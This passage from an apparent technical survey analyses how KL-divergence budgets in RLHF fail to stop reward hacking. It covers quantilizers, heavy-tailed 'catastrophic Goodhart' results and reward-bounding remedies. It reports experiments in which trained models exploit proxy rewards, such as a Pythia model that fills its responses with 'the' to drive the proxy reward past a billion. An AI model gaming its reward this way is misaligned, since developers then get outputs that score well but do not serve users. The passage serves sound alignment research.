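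The choice of divergence matters even when the budget is very small. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, study quantities such as wind speed, where engineers must estimate the chance of exceeding a level higher than any in the data. They ask how high that chance could be if the true distribution lies within a given divergence of the fitted one. Any KL budget, however small, allows a distribution whose chance of exceeding a high level is at least a constant divided by the squared logarithm of the fitted chance. When the fitted chance falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, this lower bound falls only by a factor of four. If the budget instead limits a Rényi divergence of order above 1, the worst-case tail is still heavier than the fitted one, but much less so. For example, if the fitted chance of exceeding x falls as x^−4, the worst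 case at order 2 falls roughly as x^−2.

### Methods that limit the ratio

Some ways of using a proxy reward automatically limit the likelihood ratio. In best-of-n sampling, a response can be selected only if it is among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n·π_ref(y), so the ratio is at most n. With n = 1,000, a harmful event that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model reaches at most one in a thousand, even if the reward model gives the harmful responses its highest scores.

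The KL divergence of best-of-n follows from a short calculation. Replace each response's score by its rank u, the share of reference responses that score lower. If no two responses tie, u is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference model, and the highest of n ranks has density n·u^(n−1). The likelihood ratio at rank u is also n·u^(n−1), so the divergence is

log n + (n−1)·E[log u] = log n − (n−1)/n,

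because log u averages −1/n over the winning responses. Mroueh shows that many earlier papers treated this formula as exact when in general it is an upper bound. Ties lower the true value: if the reward model gives every response the same score, best-of-n with random tie-breaking is simply the reference model, and the divergence is zero.

Mroueh also bounds the Rényi divergences of best-of-n. For n = 1,000, the bounds are 5.9 nats for KL divergence and 6.2 nats at order 2, and the largest possible log-ratio is 6.9. Because these values are close, the KL divergence is a fair indication of how far best-of-n can raise the probability of any event. This is not true of an arbitrary policy, which could be within 5.9 nats of the reference model and still have a 48% chance of producing the one-in-a-million event.

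Quantilizers cap the probability ratio by definition. Jessica Taylor proposed them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as a safer alternative to systems that always choose the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a reference distribution by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction φ, in proportion to their reference probabilities. Each action in that fraction becomes 1/φ times as probable as under the reference, and the others drop to zero. If no actions tie at the threshold, the KL divergence and every Rényi divergence equal log(1/φ).

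For any cost that is never negative, expected cost is then at most 1/φ times its value under the reference distribution. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times the reference value, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. The bound holds even if nobody has identified the cost function beforehand, and it holds for costs of any size or tail as long as their average under the reference distribution is finite. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this guarantee. If no action may become more than 1/φ times as probable as under the reference distribution, giving the highest-scoring actions the maximum allowed probability and the rest zero raises the expected proxy reward the most.

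Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends the guarantee to errors in the proxy. In terms of the reward error X = U − V, suppose that X averages at most m under the reference model and that the proxy never underrates an action by more than c. Applying the ratio cap to the non-negative quantity X + c gives

E_π[V] ≥ E_π[U] − m/φ − c·(1−φ)/φ.

The guarantee holds even if the proxy overrates some actions without limit, provided the average error under the reference distribution stays finite. Carey proves that if the proxy can also underrate actions without limit, only copying the reference distribution has any guarantee. This is because large overratings and underratings can cancel in the reference average, and a quantilizer may keep the overrated actions while dropping the underrated ones.

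Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misspecified rewards, including a walking robot whose proxy reward was how far it leaned forward. In all three, the quantilizers achieved higher true reward than reinforcement learning on the proxy, which exploited the error. A 0.01-quantilizer was also substantially better than plain imitation of the human demonstrations on the walking task, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. These quantilizers were trained networks that approximated a true quantilizer from a limited set of demonstrations, so the ratio cap did not strictly hold.

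The exact optimum of KL-penalised training has the same property when the proxy is bounded. Its likelihood ratio is exp(U(y)/β) divided by the reference average of exp(U/β). If U has range B, the ratio cannot exceed e^(B/β). In the two-response example, B was 1 and β was 0.417, so no event can become more than 11 times as probable, and an event with probability one in a million can rise to at most 11 in a million. The cap grows exponentially with B/β, reaching about 22,000 at B/β = 10, and there is no cap for an unbounded proxy.

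A trained network may exceed this cap, even if its average reward and divergence look close to optimal. If a developer knows only that the network beats the reference model on the penalised objective, they can conclude only that its KL divergence from the reference model is at most B/β, or 2.4 nats in the example. That limit alone does not rule out a 21% chance of the one-in-a-million event.

### Totals over prompts and tokens

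A KL budget usually caps only the mean over prompts. With an average budget of 1 nat, a policy can diverge by 100 nats on each of 1% of prompts if it matches the reference model on the rest. Making a one-in-a-million event certain takes only 13.8 nats, so the policy could do this on 7% of all prompts.

The average also depends on who supplies the prompts. A class that makes up 1% of the training prompts might be everything one user sends. The copyright definition avoids this problem by applying the cap to each prompt separately. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), a later analysis of the same definition, writes k_x for the cap on prompt x and calls a model k-near access-free only if no k_x exceeds k.

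Even a cap that applies to every prompt limits harm only relative to what the reference model would do with that prompt. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a user who pastes in a copyrighted text and asks the model to print it. The reference model would comply, so p is close to 1 and the inequality permits the copy. They regard this as reasonable for copyright, since a word processor would do the same. It is less reassuring for dangerous instructions, because a prompt that gets the reference model to misbehave raises p and therefore the limit on q.

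The divergence also adds up over the tokens of a response. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it, so its log-ratio is the sum of the tokens' log-ratios. The total KL divergence is therefore the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over responses from the new policy. Even at 0.04 nats per token, a response of 256 tokens uses about 10 nats.

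An agent that writes 100,000 tokens during a task would use 4,000 nats at the same rate. Keeping the whole run within 10 nats would require an average of 0.0001 nats per token. A policy could follow the reference model almost everywhere and use 13.8 nats on a single decision, which would make a one-in-a-million action certain at an average of 0.00014 nats per token. Cohen and colleagues found that their trained agents used most of their 10- or 20-nat budgets early in a conversation, and they advise developers to consider total KL divergence rather than divergence per token.

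The stronger measures also accumulate. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) states that Rényi divergences add over independent parts, and ratio caps multiply. A 0.1-quantilizer can make an action up to ten times more probable, so an agent that makes six decisions this way can make a particular sequence of six actions up to a million times more probable. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. Quantilizing over complete plans would keep the limit at a factor of ten, but the system would have to generate and score whole plans before acting.

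A longer run also gives the reference model more opportunities to cause harm. If it takes a harmful action with probability one in a million at each step, it has about a 1% chance of taking at least one over 10,000 steps. With p = 1%, a budget of 1 nat for the entire run allows q to reach 36%.

### Events the reference model almost never produces

Cohen and colleagues also point out that an outcome to which the reference model assigns zero probability remains impossible under any finite KL budget. This gives little protection in practice, because language models compute probabilities with a softmax, which gives every token a nonzero probability.

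At each step, the reference model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, exp(z_i)/Σ exp(z_j). An exponential is always positive, so every token gets some probability. If a token scores 20 points below one that has nearly all the probability, its probability is about two in a billion. A policy that always chooses the unlikely token at that step has a KL divergence of about 20 nats from the reference model there. Developers can set a token's probability to zero by removing it from the vocabulary during generation, but harmful responses use the same words as harmless ones.

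A KL budget doesn't necessarily give more protection against long harmful responses than short ones. Any particular string of several hundred tokens has a minute probability under the reference model, but a policy can make harmful responses common without forcing a particular string. Suppose the reference model begins to comply with a dangerous request in one in a million responses, and completes the instructions in half of those. A policy that always begins to comply and then follows the reference model gives the instructions in half its responses. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 13.8 nats, all of which comes from the opening.

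Developers also have to estimate p, and testing can't easily establish that an event is very rare. If none of 10,000 responses from the reference model is harmful, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 0.03%. At p = 0.03%, a KL budget of 1 nat allows q to reach 18%, while a ratio cap with k = 1 would keep q below 0.1%.

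## Unbounded rewards and heavy tails

A very rare response can dominate an average if its score is high enough. The guarantees for average reward rule this out by assuming bounded or light-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues prove that some such assumption is necessary. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, any KL budget above zero allows policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward.

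### How a policy can gain reward from the tail

A reward U has a heavy upper tail if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. Lognormal distributions and power-law tails such as t^−3 have this property.

Theorem 1 of the paper concerns only the distribution of scores. Suppose we start from the reference model's distribution and multiply the probability of every score above a high threshold t by the same factor, so that those scores have total probability c/t. We then scale down the probabilities of the other scores so that the total stays 1. The scores above t now contribute at least t · c/t = c to the average, so for large t the average rises by about c or more.

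The cost is the two-outcome divergence from the previous section with q = c/t, and it is at most

(c/t) · log(1/p).

When the reward has a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL divergence needed to raise the average reward by about c tends to zero as t grows. The table shows this divergence, in nats, for c = 10.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | p = t^−3 | p = e^(−√t) | p = e^(−t) |
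|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 0.67 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 0.26 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 0.010 | 10.00 |

The first two tails are heavy, so a policy can make the same gain with less KL divergence by aiming for rarer, higher scores. With the power law, the gain is actually about 15, because scores above t average 1.5t. With the exponential tail, the higher scores are offset by their greater rarity, so the same gain still takes about 10 nats. This is the contrast in Theorem 2, which shows that under light tails a bounded divergence implies a bounded average score.

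The gain in average reward can even grow while the KL divergence shrinks. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this by raising the probability of scores above t to t^−0.8 instead of c/t. For the power law in the table and t = 10 billion, the average reward then rises by more than 100 with a KL divergence of about 0.0000005 nats. However large the penalty coefficient β is, a high enough t makes E[U] − β·KL exceed any given number, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

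### From scores to language models

Theorem 3 shows that a language model can realise the same construction, although training changes the probabilities of tokens rather than scores. The new model multiplies the reference model's probability of every complete response that scores above t by one factor, and that of every other response by another. Responses with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the new and reference distributions is the same over responses as over scores.

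A policy can then generate this distribution one token at a time, by giving each next token the probability it has among reweighted responses that begin the same way. The total divergence is tiny, so the average per token is too, and a cap on either does not rule out this policy.

The proof assumes that, as in text generation, choosing a token determines the next state exactly and the reward depends only on the finished text. An agent that trades shares doesn't fit this description, because it can make a risky trade more probable but can't change the odds that the trade pays off. Theorem 3 therefore doesn't directly cover such an agent, although the agent's reward may well have heavier tails than a language model's.

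### What "catastrophic Goodhart" means

Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for a policy with an arbitrarily high proxy reward whose true utility, V, is no better than the reference model's. The name refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The result assumes that V is light-tailed, which ensures that its average approaches the reference model's as the KL divergence approaches zero.

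The definition doesn't require harm. In the last row of the table, the new policy behaves like the reference model in all but about one response in 100,000. If V has a range of 1, its average can change by at most 0.00001. The proxy reward would rise by 15, but the developers would have essentially the model they started with.

Such a policy would also be hard to recognise from its outputs, since a reviewer who read 1,000 responses would have about a 1% chance of seeing an exploit. The rare exploit's importance depends on how bad it is, and if V is light-tailed, it can't be bad enough to move the average.

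### Heavy-tailed losses

Theorem 1 also applies to the loss −V, because it does not require the heavy-tailed quantity to be a reward. The theorem therefore implies that if losses are heavy-tailed under the reference model, an arbitrarily small KL budget permits an arbitrarily large expected loss.

Suppose the reference model causes a loss above t with probability t^−3, for t of at least 1. Its average loss is 1.5. A policy with a KL divergence of at most 0.0003 nats from the reference model can raise the average loss to about 16.5 by causing a loss of more than a million in one response out of 100,000. A cap on the likelihood ratio would prevent this. If no response may become more than e times as probable as it is under the reference model, the average loss cannot exceed 4.1.

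This is a more serious problem for safety than catastrophic Goodhart. The KL budget fails to exclude the harmful policy no matter how accurate the proxy reward is. An accurate proxy would still steer training away from that policy, but that protection comes from the proxy rather than the budget.

If the utility V has a heavy upper tail, a tiny KL budget can permit large gains in utility. If V and the reward error X are both heavy-tailed, the same budget permits large gains in utility, error, or both, but it also permits a large gain in error together with a large loss of utility. A high proxy reward is then weak evidence of which has happened. That depends on the true utility of the most overrated responses, which can't be derived from the divergence or the tails of U.

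### Light tails and independent errors

Theorem 4 gives conditions under which optimising a flawed proxy works. If X and V are light-tailed and V has no upper limit, then the average of V under the optimal KL-penalised policy goes to infinity as β falls to zero. The theorem omits the requirement that X and V be independent under the reference model, although the heading above it and the paper's discussion include it. The last step of the proof also appears to assume the infinite limit. Independence allows a more direct argument.

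The optimal policy weights each response by exp(U/β), which factorises:

exp(U/β) = exp(X/β) · exp(V/β).

Since X and V are independent under the reference model, they remain independent after this reweighting, and the factor for X has no effect on the distribution of V. The average utility is therefore

E_π*[V] = E_ref[ V·exp(V/β) ] / E_ref[ exp(V/β) ],

exactly as if training had used V itself. Its derivative with respect to 1/β is the variance of V under the new policy, which is positive, so V keeps rising as β falls.

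For example, let utility V and independent error X be normal with standard deviations of 2 and 1. At β = 1, V rises by 4 and X by 1, and the KL divergence is 2.5 nats. Tripling the standard deviation of X leaves the gain in V at 4 but raises the divergence to 6.5 nats. Under a penalty, independent error therefore increases the divergence without reducing utility. Under a cap of 2.5 nats, the noisier reward would raise V by only about 2.5.

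The theorem also needs more than light tails, because with exponential tails no optimal policy exists once β is too small. If V and X are exponential with means of 1 and 2, the optimal policy exists only for β above 2, and the average of V stays below 2 throughout that range. For the average of V to grow without limit as β falls to zero, E_ref[exp(U/β)] must be finite for every β, as it is for normal distributions.

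Independence is the less realistic condition. A learned reward tends to make particular mistakes on particular kinds of text, and those texts may have unusually low utility. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail in practice. They suggest that dependence explains why other researchers have seen true utility fall under heavy optimisation, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed.

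The paper gives a counterexample in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. Utility V is standard normal. The error X is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. A score of 10 is far more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large error than from an excellent response. The paper says the average of V approaches 0, but the calculation gives 1, because a higher V between −1 and 1 still makes a high score more likely. The counterexample still holds, since average utility approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. At β = 0.5, V averages 0.49, compared with 2 under independent error.

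The outcome is worse if the large errors occur only when V is between −2 and −1. By the same calculation, the average of V then goes to −1, below the reference model's average of 0. Light-tailed errors can therefore cause harm if they are concentrated on bad responses.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, study dependence between the goal and the error directly. When the two are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, selecting ever higher proxy values still raises the goal without limit. For KL-penalised training, the corresponding shift in V is

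( Var(V) + Cov(V, X) ) / β.

This is always positive if V has the larger variance, but it can be negative if X does. For example, if V has variance 1, X has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5, training at β = 1 raises U by 2 and lowers V by 0.5.

### Selecting only the highest scores

Kwa and colleagues also consider a simpler kind of optimisation, which keeps only responses with U above a threshold t. Theorems 5 and 6 describe what happens to V as t rises, assuming X and V are independent.

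In Theorem 5, the error X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. Subexponential means that when the sum of two independent draws is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. If V also has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than X, the average of V among the selected responses returns to the reference average. In Theorem 6, the tail of X falls faster than any exponential, V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and the average of V among the selected responses goes to infinity.

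The two cases differ because a high score is much weaker evidence of high V when the error is heavy-tailed than when it is light-tailed. Suppose a heavy-tailed error exceeds t with probability t^−3 and the threshold is 1,000. A response with V = 10 is then only 3% more likely to pass than one with V = 0. If the error is instead standard normal, which is light-tailed, and the threshold is 10, a response with V = 1 is about 15,000 times more likely to pass than one with V = 0.

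Theorem 1 concerns small budgets, whereas in these results the divergence grows without limit as the selected fraction shrinks, as it does for a quantilizer. The results show that strong optimisation against heavy-tailed error is futile even when the budget is large.

A synthetic best-of-n experiment in the paper shows the same pattern at finite n. V had twice the standard deviation of X, except where X had infinite variance, and n went up to 65,536. With normal error, V rose throughout. With lognormal or Student-t error, V rose at first but, in five of six combinations, began to decline at around 100 or 1,000 samples (about 4 to 6 nats of KL divergence). With error from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, V never rose significantly above zero.

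*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. With a uniformly distributed goal and exponential error, the expected goal plateaus. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. The paper's rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors is that even a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 to the goal shouldn't be used to select fewer than the top 14% of options.

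"Harmful" here means worse than stopping earlier. If X and V are independent, selection by threshold can't push the average utility V below its reference value, because a higher V always makes a response at least as likely to pass. Harm relative to the reference model therefore requires X and V to be dependent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error X has mean zero and the same variance at every value of V, but its tail is heaviest where V is lowest. The average V then falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

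When the error depends on the goal, a lighter-tailed error isn't always safer. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the goal is exponentially distributed and large errors tend to occur where the goal is small. Selection drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter power-law tail.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) applies similar reasoning to tasks with checkable answers. Best-of-n sampling selects the response with the highest reward, so its accuracy at large n depends on whether correct or incorrect responses have the heavier reward tail.

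### What measurements of reward models show

Whether the theorems describe a real danger depends partly on how heavy the tails of actual reward models are. Kwa and colleagues examined Starling 7B-alpha and a small OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The Pythia model's scores looked approximately normal. Starling's were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution and an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

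Random tokens are a poor stand-in for a reference model, so the researchers also sampled 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens from Llama 7B-chat and scored them with Starling. These scores were again close to normal. The Hill estimator, which should settle at a positive value if the tail follows a power law, did not settle.

Sampling can't reach very rare responses, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding adversarial inputs. The best sequence scored 2.2377, against an average of −0.3329 for Llama's own responses, and had a log-probability of −1,339.70 under Llama. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama would gain

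0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) ≈ 0.026

in average reward, at a cost of about

0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.70) ≈ 13.35 nats.

(The paper prints both plus signs as minus signs, but its results require plus signs.) For comparison, the power-law example above gained at least 10 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats.

The search is weaker evidence than the size of this gap suggests. It was designed to find high reward regardless of divergence, and the string it found has a negative log-probability of about 10 nats per token under the reference model, which makes it hardly more probable than random text. A dangerous tail would consist of responses that are rare under the reference model but more probable than this string. The researchers acknowledge that they searched only a small part of the space of sequences.

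Tails are also difficult to estimate from samples. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) measured the tails of toxicity scores with the index ξ, which is positive for power-law tails and zero for exponential ones. Adding noise to a model appeared to raise ξ by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but the difference shrank to 0.009 with 30,000. Scores bounded between 0 and 1 also gave apparent indices of about 0.9 to 1.2, which fell to around zero or slightly below after a logit transformation removed the effect of the upper bound.

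Zhou considers these results consistent with Kwa and colleagues' conclusion and notes that the bounded-scale problem doesn't affect their raw reward scores. But even a large sample may not rule out a heavy tail. With the top 5% of 16,000 scores, or 800 scores, the standard error of ξ is about 0.035. An estimate of zero would then be compatible with ξ = 0.05, which corresponds to a power-law tail of t^−20 and is heavy enough for Theorem 1 to apply.

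Even if the true index were zero, the reward could still be heavy-tailed. The lognormal distribution and the tail e^(−√t) in the table both have ξ = 0, and both are heavy. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) models rewards as a mixture of two normal distributions and finds that the highest of n ≥ 32 rewards closely follows a Gumbel distribution. That fit is also compatible with heavy tails, because maxima from a lognormal converge to the Gumbel form, as do maxima from light-tailed distributions such as the normal.

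More recent reward models also look light-tailed where researchers have checked. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) presents 5,000 Skywork-Reward-V2 scores for each of two partial solutions by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to a competition mathematics problem. The upper tails closely matched a truncated normal distribution. Two examples can't establish a general rule, especially since tails may differ between prompts.

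Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) found such differences in *Best-of-Tails* by estimating tails separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses for each. However, they scaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and a "heavy tail" in their paper means that many responses score near the maximum. Their estimates therefore don't show heavy tails in the sense of Theorem 1, but they suggest that measurements pooled over prompts could miss a few prompts with unusual tails.

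All of this evidence concerns U, while the theorems about utility concern X and V. A light-tailed U usually means a light-tailed error, but Kwa and colleagues note that heavy tails in X and V could in principle cancel. They also expect heavy-tailed errors to be more likely in future reward sources, because heavy tails are common in real-world quantities.

### Whether training would find these policies

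Because every real reward model has some maximum score, Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well up to its maximum. The maximum puts a lower bound on the KL divergence the exploit needs. If the power-law reward in the table stopped at 1,000, raising the average by 10 would require at least about 0.17 nats, whereas with a maximum of several million it would require near 0.0003 nats.

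Theorem 1 shows that bad policies exist within the budget, but not that training finds them. Under the power law, the reference model produces a score above a million once in 10^18 responses, so an algorithm that learns from its own samples would practically never encounter one by chance. If it did, the score would be an obvious outlier in the training logs, and developers could inspect the response. Training is more likely to find a bad policy if scores rise gradually towards the exploit, or if the model has learned how the reward works and can produce a high-scoring response deliberately.

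Kwa and colleagues tested a case where the model could learn to exploit the reward error gradually. They trained Pythia 1B with PPO on a proxy reward that added a heavy-tailed error to an ordinary reward model's score, which they treated as the true utility. The error depended on how often the response contained the word "the". The training software adjusted the KL penalty to move the KL divergence towards a target of 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later, it filled its responses with the word, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion.

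The experiment shows that PPO can find an exploit when each small step towards it increases the reward. The researchers built the error themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary reward models contain one. They also say that the result depends on training settings. The 0.5 nats was a KL target rather than a cap, so the final policy may have moved further than that from the reference.

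For penalised training, the researchers think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow than that divergence goes to zero. If both grow, utility might rise too. They are more pessimistic about a binding cap on divergence. In their toy model, a policy can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme the exploits are. More extreme exploits use more of the budget, so the policy has to reduce divergence elsewhere. Once the average reward is large, lowering quality reduces it much less than exploiting less often would. They therefore expect true utility to end up near the reference value.

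### Bounding the reward

The most direct remedy is to bound the reward before using it in training, by clipping scores at a fixed value or passing them through σ. With σ, a response with a raw score of a million gets a reward of at most 1, and a policy can't raise its average reward by 0.1 without changing at least 10% of its responses. Because the reward is now bounded, a KL penalty again implies a cap on KL divergence.

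The transformation has to act on each response's score. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying σ to the average reward does not solve the problem, because a few extreme responses can still raise the average enough to bring σ close to its maximum while the policy's divergence and any gain in utility stay near zero.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested bounded rewards in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), subtracts the score of a reference response and applies the sigmoid function σ to the difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the result is the predicted probability that a rater prefers the new response to the reference. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the trained model's answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning. The table gives the length-controlled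 win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark after one pass through the training data.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping failed, which suggests that bounding the reward at each moment isn't enough. The clipping window moved with the running mean, so its ceiling could rise with the policy's scores. A fixed ceiling did better in a separate test, where lower ceilings improved the win rate. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate, so a stronger penalty gave some of the same protection.

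On a second dataset, training on the raw score eventually made Gemma2-2B worse, and the win rates of Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B collapsed. PAR avoided this in all three. Qwen3-4B-Base showed no collapse with either reward. PAR mainly prevented later deterioration and did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Two of the authors compared 200 pairs of responses by hand. They preferred the PAR-trained model's response in 70.0% and 71.5% of cases, close to the automated judge's 68.5%.

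These results support bounding rewards in practice, but they don't test the heavy-tail theorems, because Fu and colleagues didn't measure whether the reward errors were heavy-tailed. They attribute much of the benefit to stabilizing the critic, the part of PPO that predicts future reward, which becomes unstable when rewards are very large. PAR had a smaller effect with Group Relative Policy Optimization, which doesn't train a separate critic, and this fits their explanation.

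Bounding an accurate reward can make it misspecified when the true payoffs are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, for which profit is the right reward and financial returns are heavy-tailed. Suppose the agent can take a certain gain of 0.5, or a bet that gains 1 with probability 99% and loses 1,000 with probability 1%. The bet loses 9.01 on average. If the developer clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the bet's average reward becomes 0.98, and the agent prefers it to the certain gain.

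Capping U from above but not from below avoids this mistake. Theorem 1 relies only on the upper tail of U, so the cap is enough to block it, and losses still count in full. The agent would undervalue rare large gains, but that is usually the safer error. This works only if the proxy measures the losses, because no transformation of U can restore information that U lacks.

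## Misspecified rewards within the budget

Bounding the reward stops a few extreme scores from dominating the average, but a bounded proxy can still be wrong. Suppose the proxy U and the true reward V both lie between 0 and 1, and training has raised the average of U within a KL budget. The average of V has risen only if the gain in U exceeds the growth in average error, E_π[X] − E_ref[X], where X = U − V. To establish that V has improved, developers need an upper limit on that growth, which they usually have to derive from the reward model's accuracy on the reference model's responses.

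### Error that is small on every response

The easiest case is a reward model that is within ε of V on every response. The average error then can't grow by more than 2ε, so

E_π[V] − E_ref[V] ≥ (E_π[U] − E_ref[U]) − 2ε.

If the proxy reward is always within ε = 0.1 of the true reward, a proxy gain of 0.3 implies a true gain of at least 0.1, however far the policy diverges from the reference model. A small KL budget tightens this bound. The error has a range of 2ε, so by the guarantee for bounded quantities, its average can grow by at most 2ε·√(KL/2). At 0.02 nats that is 0.02, so any proxy gain above 0.02 implies a true gain.

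Mroueh proves a related result for best-of-n sampling as his Proposition 5. If U is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ² and within ε of V everywhere, the gain in V is at most

√( 2σ²·(log n − (n−1)/n) ) + 2ε·( n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) ).

The last bracket is the largest total variation distance that best-of-n can reach. It equals 0.70 for n = 10, which makes the upper limit 1.67σ + 1.39ε. An upper limit doesn't guarantee any gain, but the same error term can also be used to get a lower limit. If the scores are normally distributed, best-of-10 raises U by 1.54σ, so V rises by at least 1.54σ − 1.39ε, which is positive as long as ε is below about 1.1σ.

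Nobody can check a reward model on every response. A held-out test measures its average error on a sample of responses from the reference model or a similar one.

### Error that is small on average

Suppose the reward model is exactly right except on a set of responses that it overrates by 1, and the reference model produces a response from this set once in a million times. On the reference model's responses, the reward model's root-mean-square error is √(10⁻⁶) = 0.001, and a test on 10,000 of them has a 99% chance of finding no error. But a policy within 1 nat of the reference model can produce the overrated responses 9.5% of the time, which raises the average error to 0.095.

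This can easily outweigh the gain in U. If the overrated responses are worth nothing and all others are worth 0.5 according to both U and V, the 1-nat policy raises U by 0.0475 and lowers V by the same amount. Training under a 1-nat cap would push the model toward exactly this policy.

A more accurate reward model helps little. If the overrated set had a probability of one in a trillion, the root-mean-square error would be a thousand times smaller, but a policy with a KL budget of 1 nat could still reach an average error of 0.043.

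The chi-squared divergence, χ², gives a much more direct link between the error under the reference model and the error under the new policy. For any policy,

E_π|X| = E_ref[ (π/π_ref)·|X| ] ≤ √( E_ref[(π/π_ref)²] · E_ref[X²] ) = √( (1 + χ²) · E_ref[X²] ).

The first step rewrites the average over the new policy as a weighted average over the reference model. The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the last step uses the definition of χ² as the average squared likelihood ratio minus one.

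In the example, the overrated responses become 95,000 times more probable, so they contribute 95,000² × 10⁻⁶, or about 9,000, to the average squared ratio. The other responses contribute less than 1. The bound is therefore √9,000 × 0.001 ≈ 0.095, which matches the actual error. Capping χ² at 1 would have kept the average error below 0.0015. It would also have kept the KL divergence below 0.7 nats, since KL never exceeds log(1 + χ²).

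This policy's KL divergence is only 1 nat because KL averages the log of the likelihood ratio over the new policy's responses, while 1 + χ² averages the ratio itself.

Applying the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to X also gives a bound on the average error in terms of KL. But the bound requires knowing E_ref[exp(λX)], which can't be calculated from the root-mean-square error alone because it gives rare large errors far more weight than E_ref[X²] does.

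Best-of-n does well by this standard. Mroueh shows that its χ² divergence is at most (n−1)²/(2n−1), which is about 499 for n = 1,000. With a root-mean-square error of 0.001, the average error of the selected responses is then at most 0.022, even though the KL divergence may be 5.9 nats. An arbitrary policy can have an average error four times as large with a KL divergence of only 1 nat.

### An upper limit on the true gain

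Mroueh's Proposition 4 concerns penalised training and does not assume that the error is small. Let π_U be the policy that maximises the penalised objective for U, and let π_V be the one that would maximise it for V. Then

E_{π_U}[V] − E_ref[V] ≤ (E_{π_U}[U] − E_ref[U]) − β·log E_{π_V}[ exp( (X − E_ref[X])/β ) ].

The last term measures how much U overrates the responses that π_V would favour. For large β it is close to their average excess error, and for small β it approaches the maximum. If the term is at least δ·KL(π_V‖π_ref) for some positive δ, and U is sub-Gaussian under the reference model, the limit on the true gain becomes

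√( 2σ²·KL(π_U‖π_ref) ) − δ·KL(π_V‖π_ref).

The condition means the overrating gets worse further from the reference model, where the reward model has less data. Mroueh uses this to explain why experimenters have seen true reward fall under heavy optimisation.

The earlier example with normally distributed V and independent error X illustrates the proposition. With standard deviations of 2 for V and 1 for X, and β = 1, training raises U by 5. The subtracted term is 0.5, so the proposition limits the gain in V to 4.5, and the actual gain is 4.

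However, the proposition can't show that training makes a model worse than the reference model. Substituting the formulas for π_U and π_V turns it into the statement that π_U scores no higher than π_V on the penalised objective for V. The right-hand side equals β·KL(π_U‖π_ref) plus the improvement π_V achieves on that objective. Neither term can be negative, so the upper bound on the gain in V is never below zero. For example, if V is standard normal under the reference model and U = −V, training on U at β = 1 lowers the mean of V by 1, but the proposition only rules out a gain of more than 1.

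### The argument that KL regularisation is too weak

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that developers should penalise χ² divergence because KL does not track how unreliable the reward model becomes. They argue that when a model is trained on a fixed set of n comparisons between responses from the reference model, overoptimisation often happens because the algorithm uses the data badly, not because the data contain too little information to avoid it.

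Their measure of how well the data cover a policy is the coverage coefficient,

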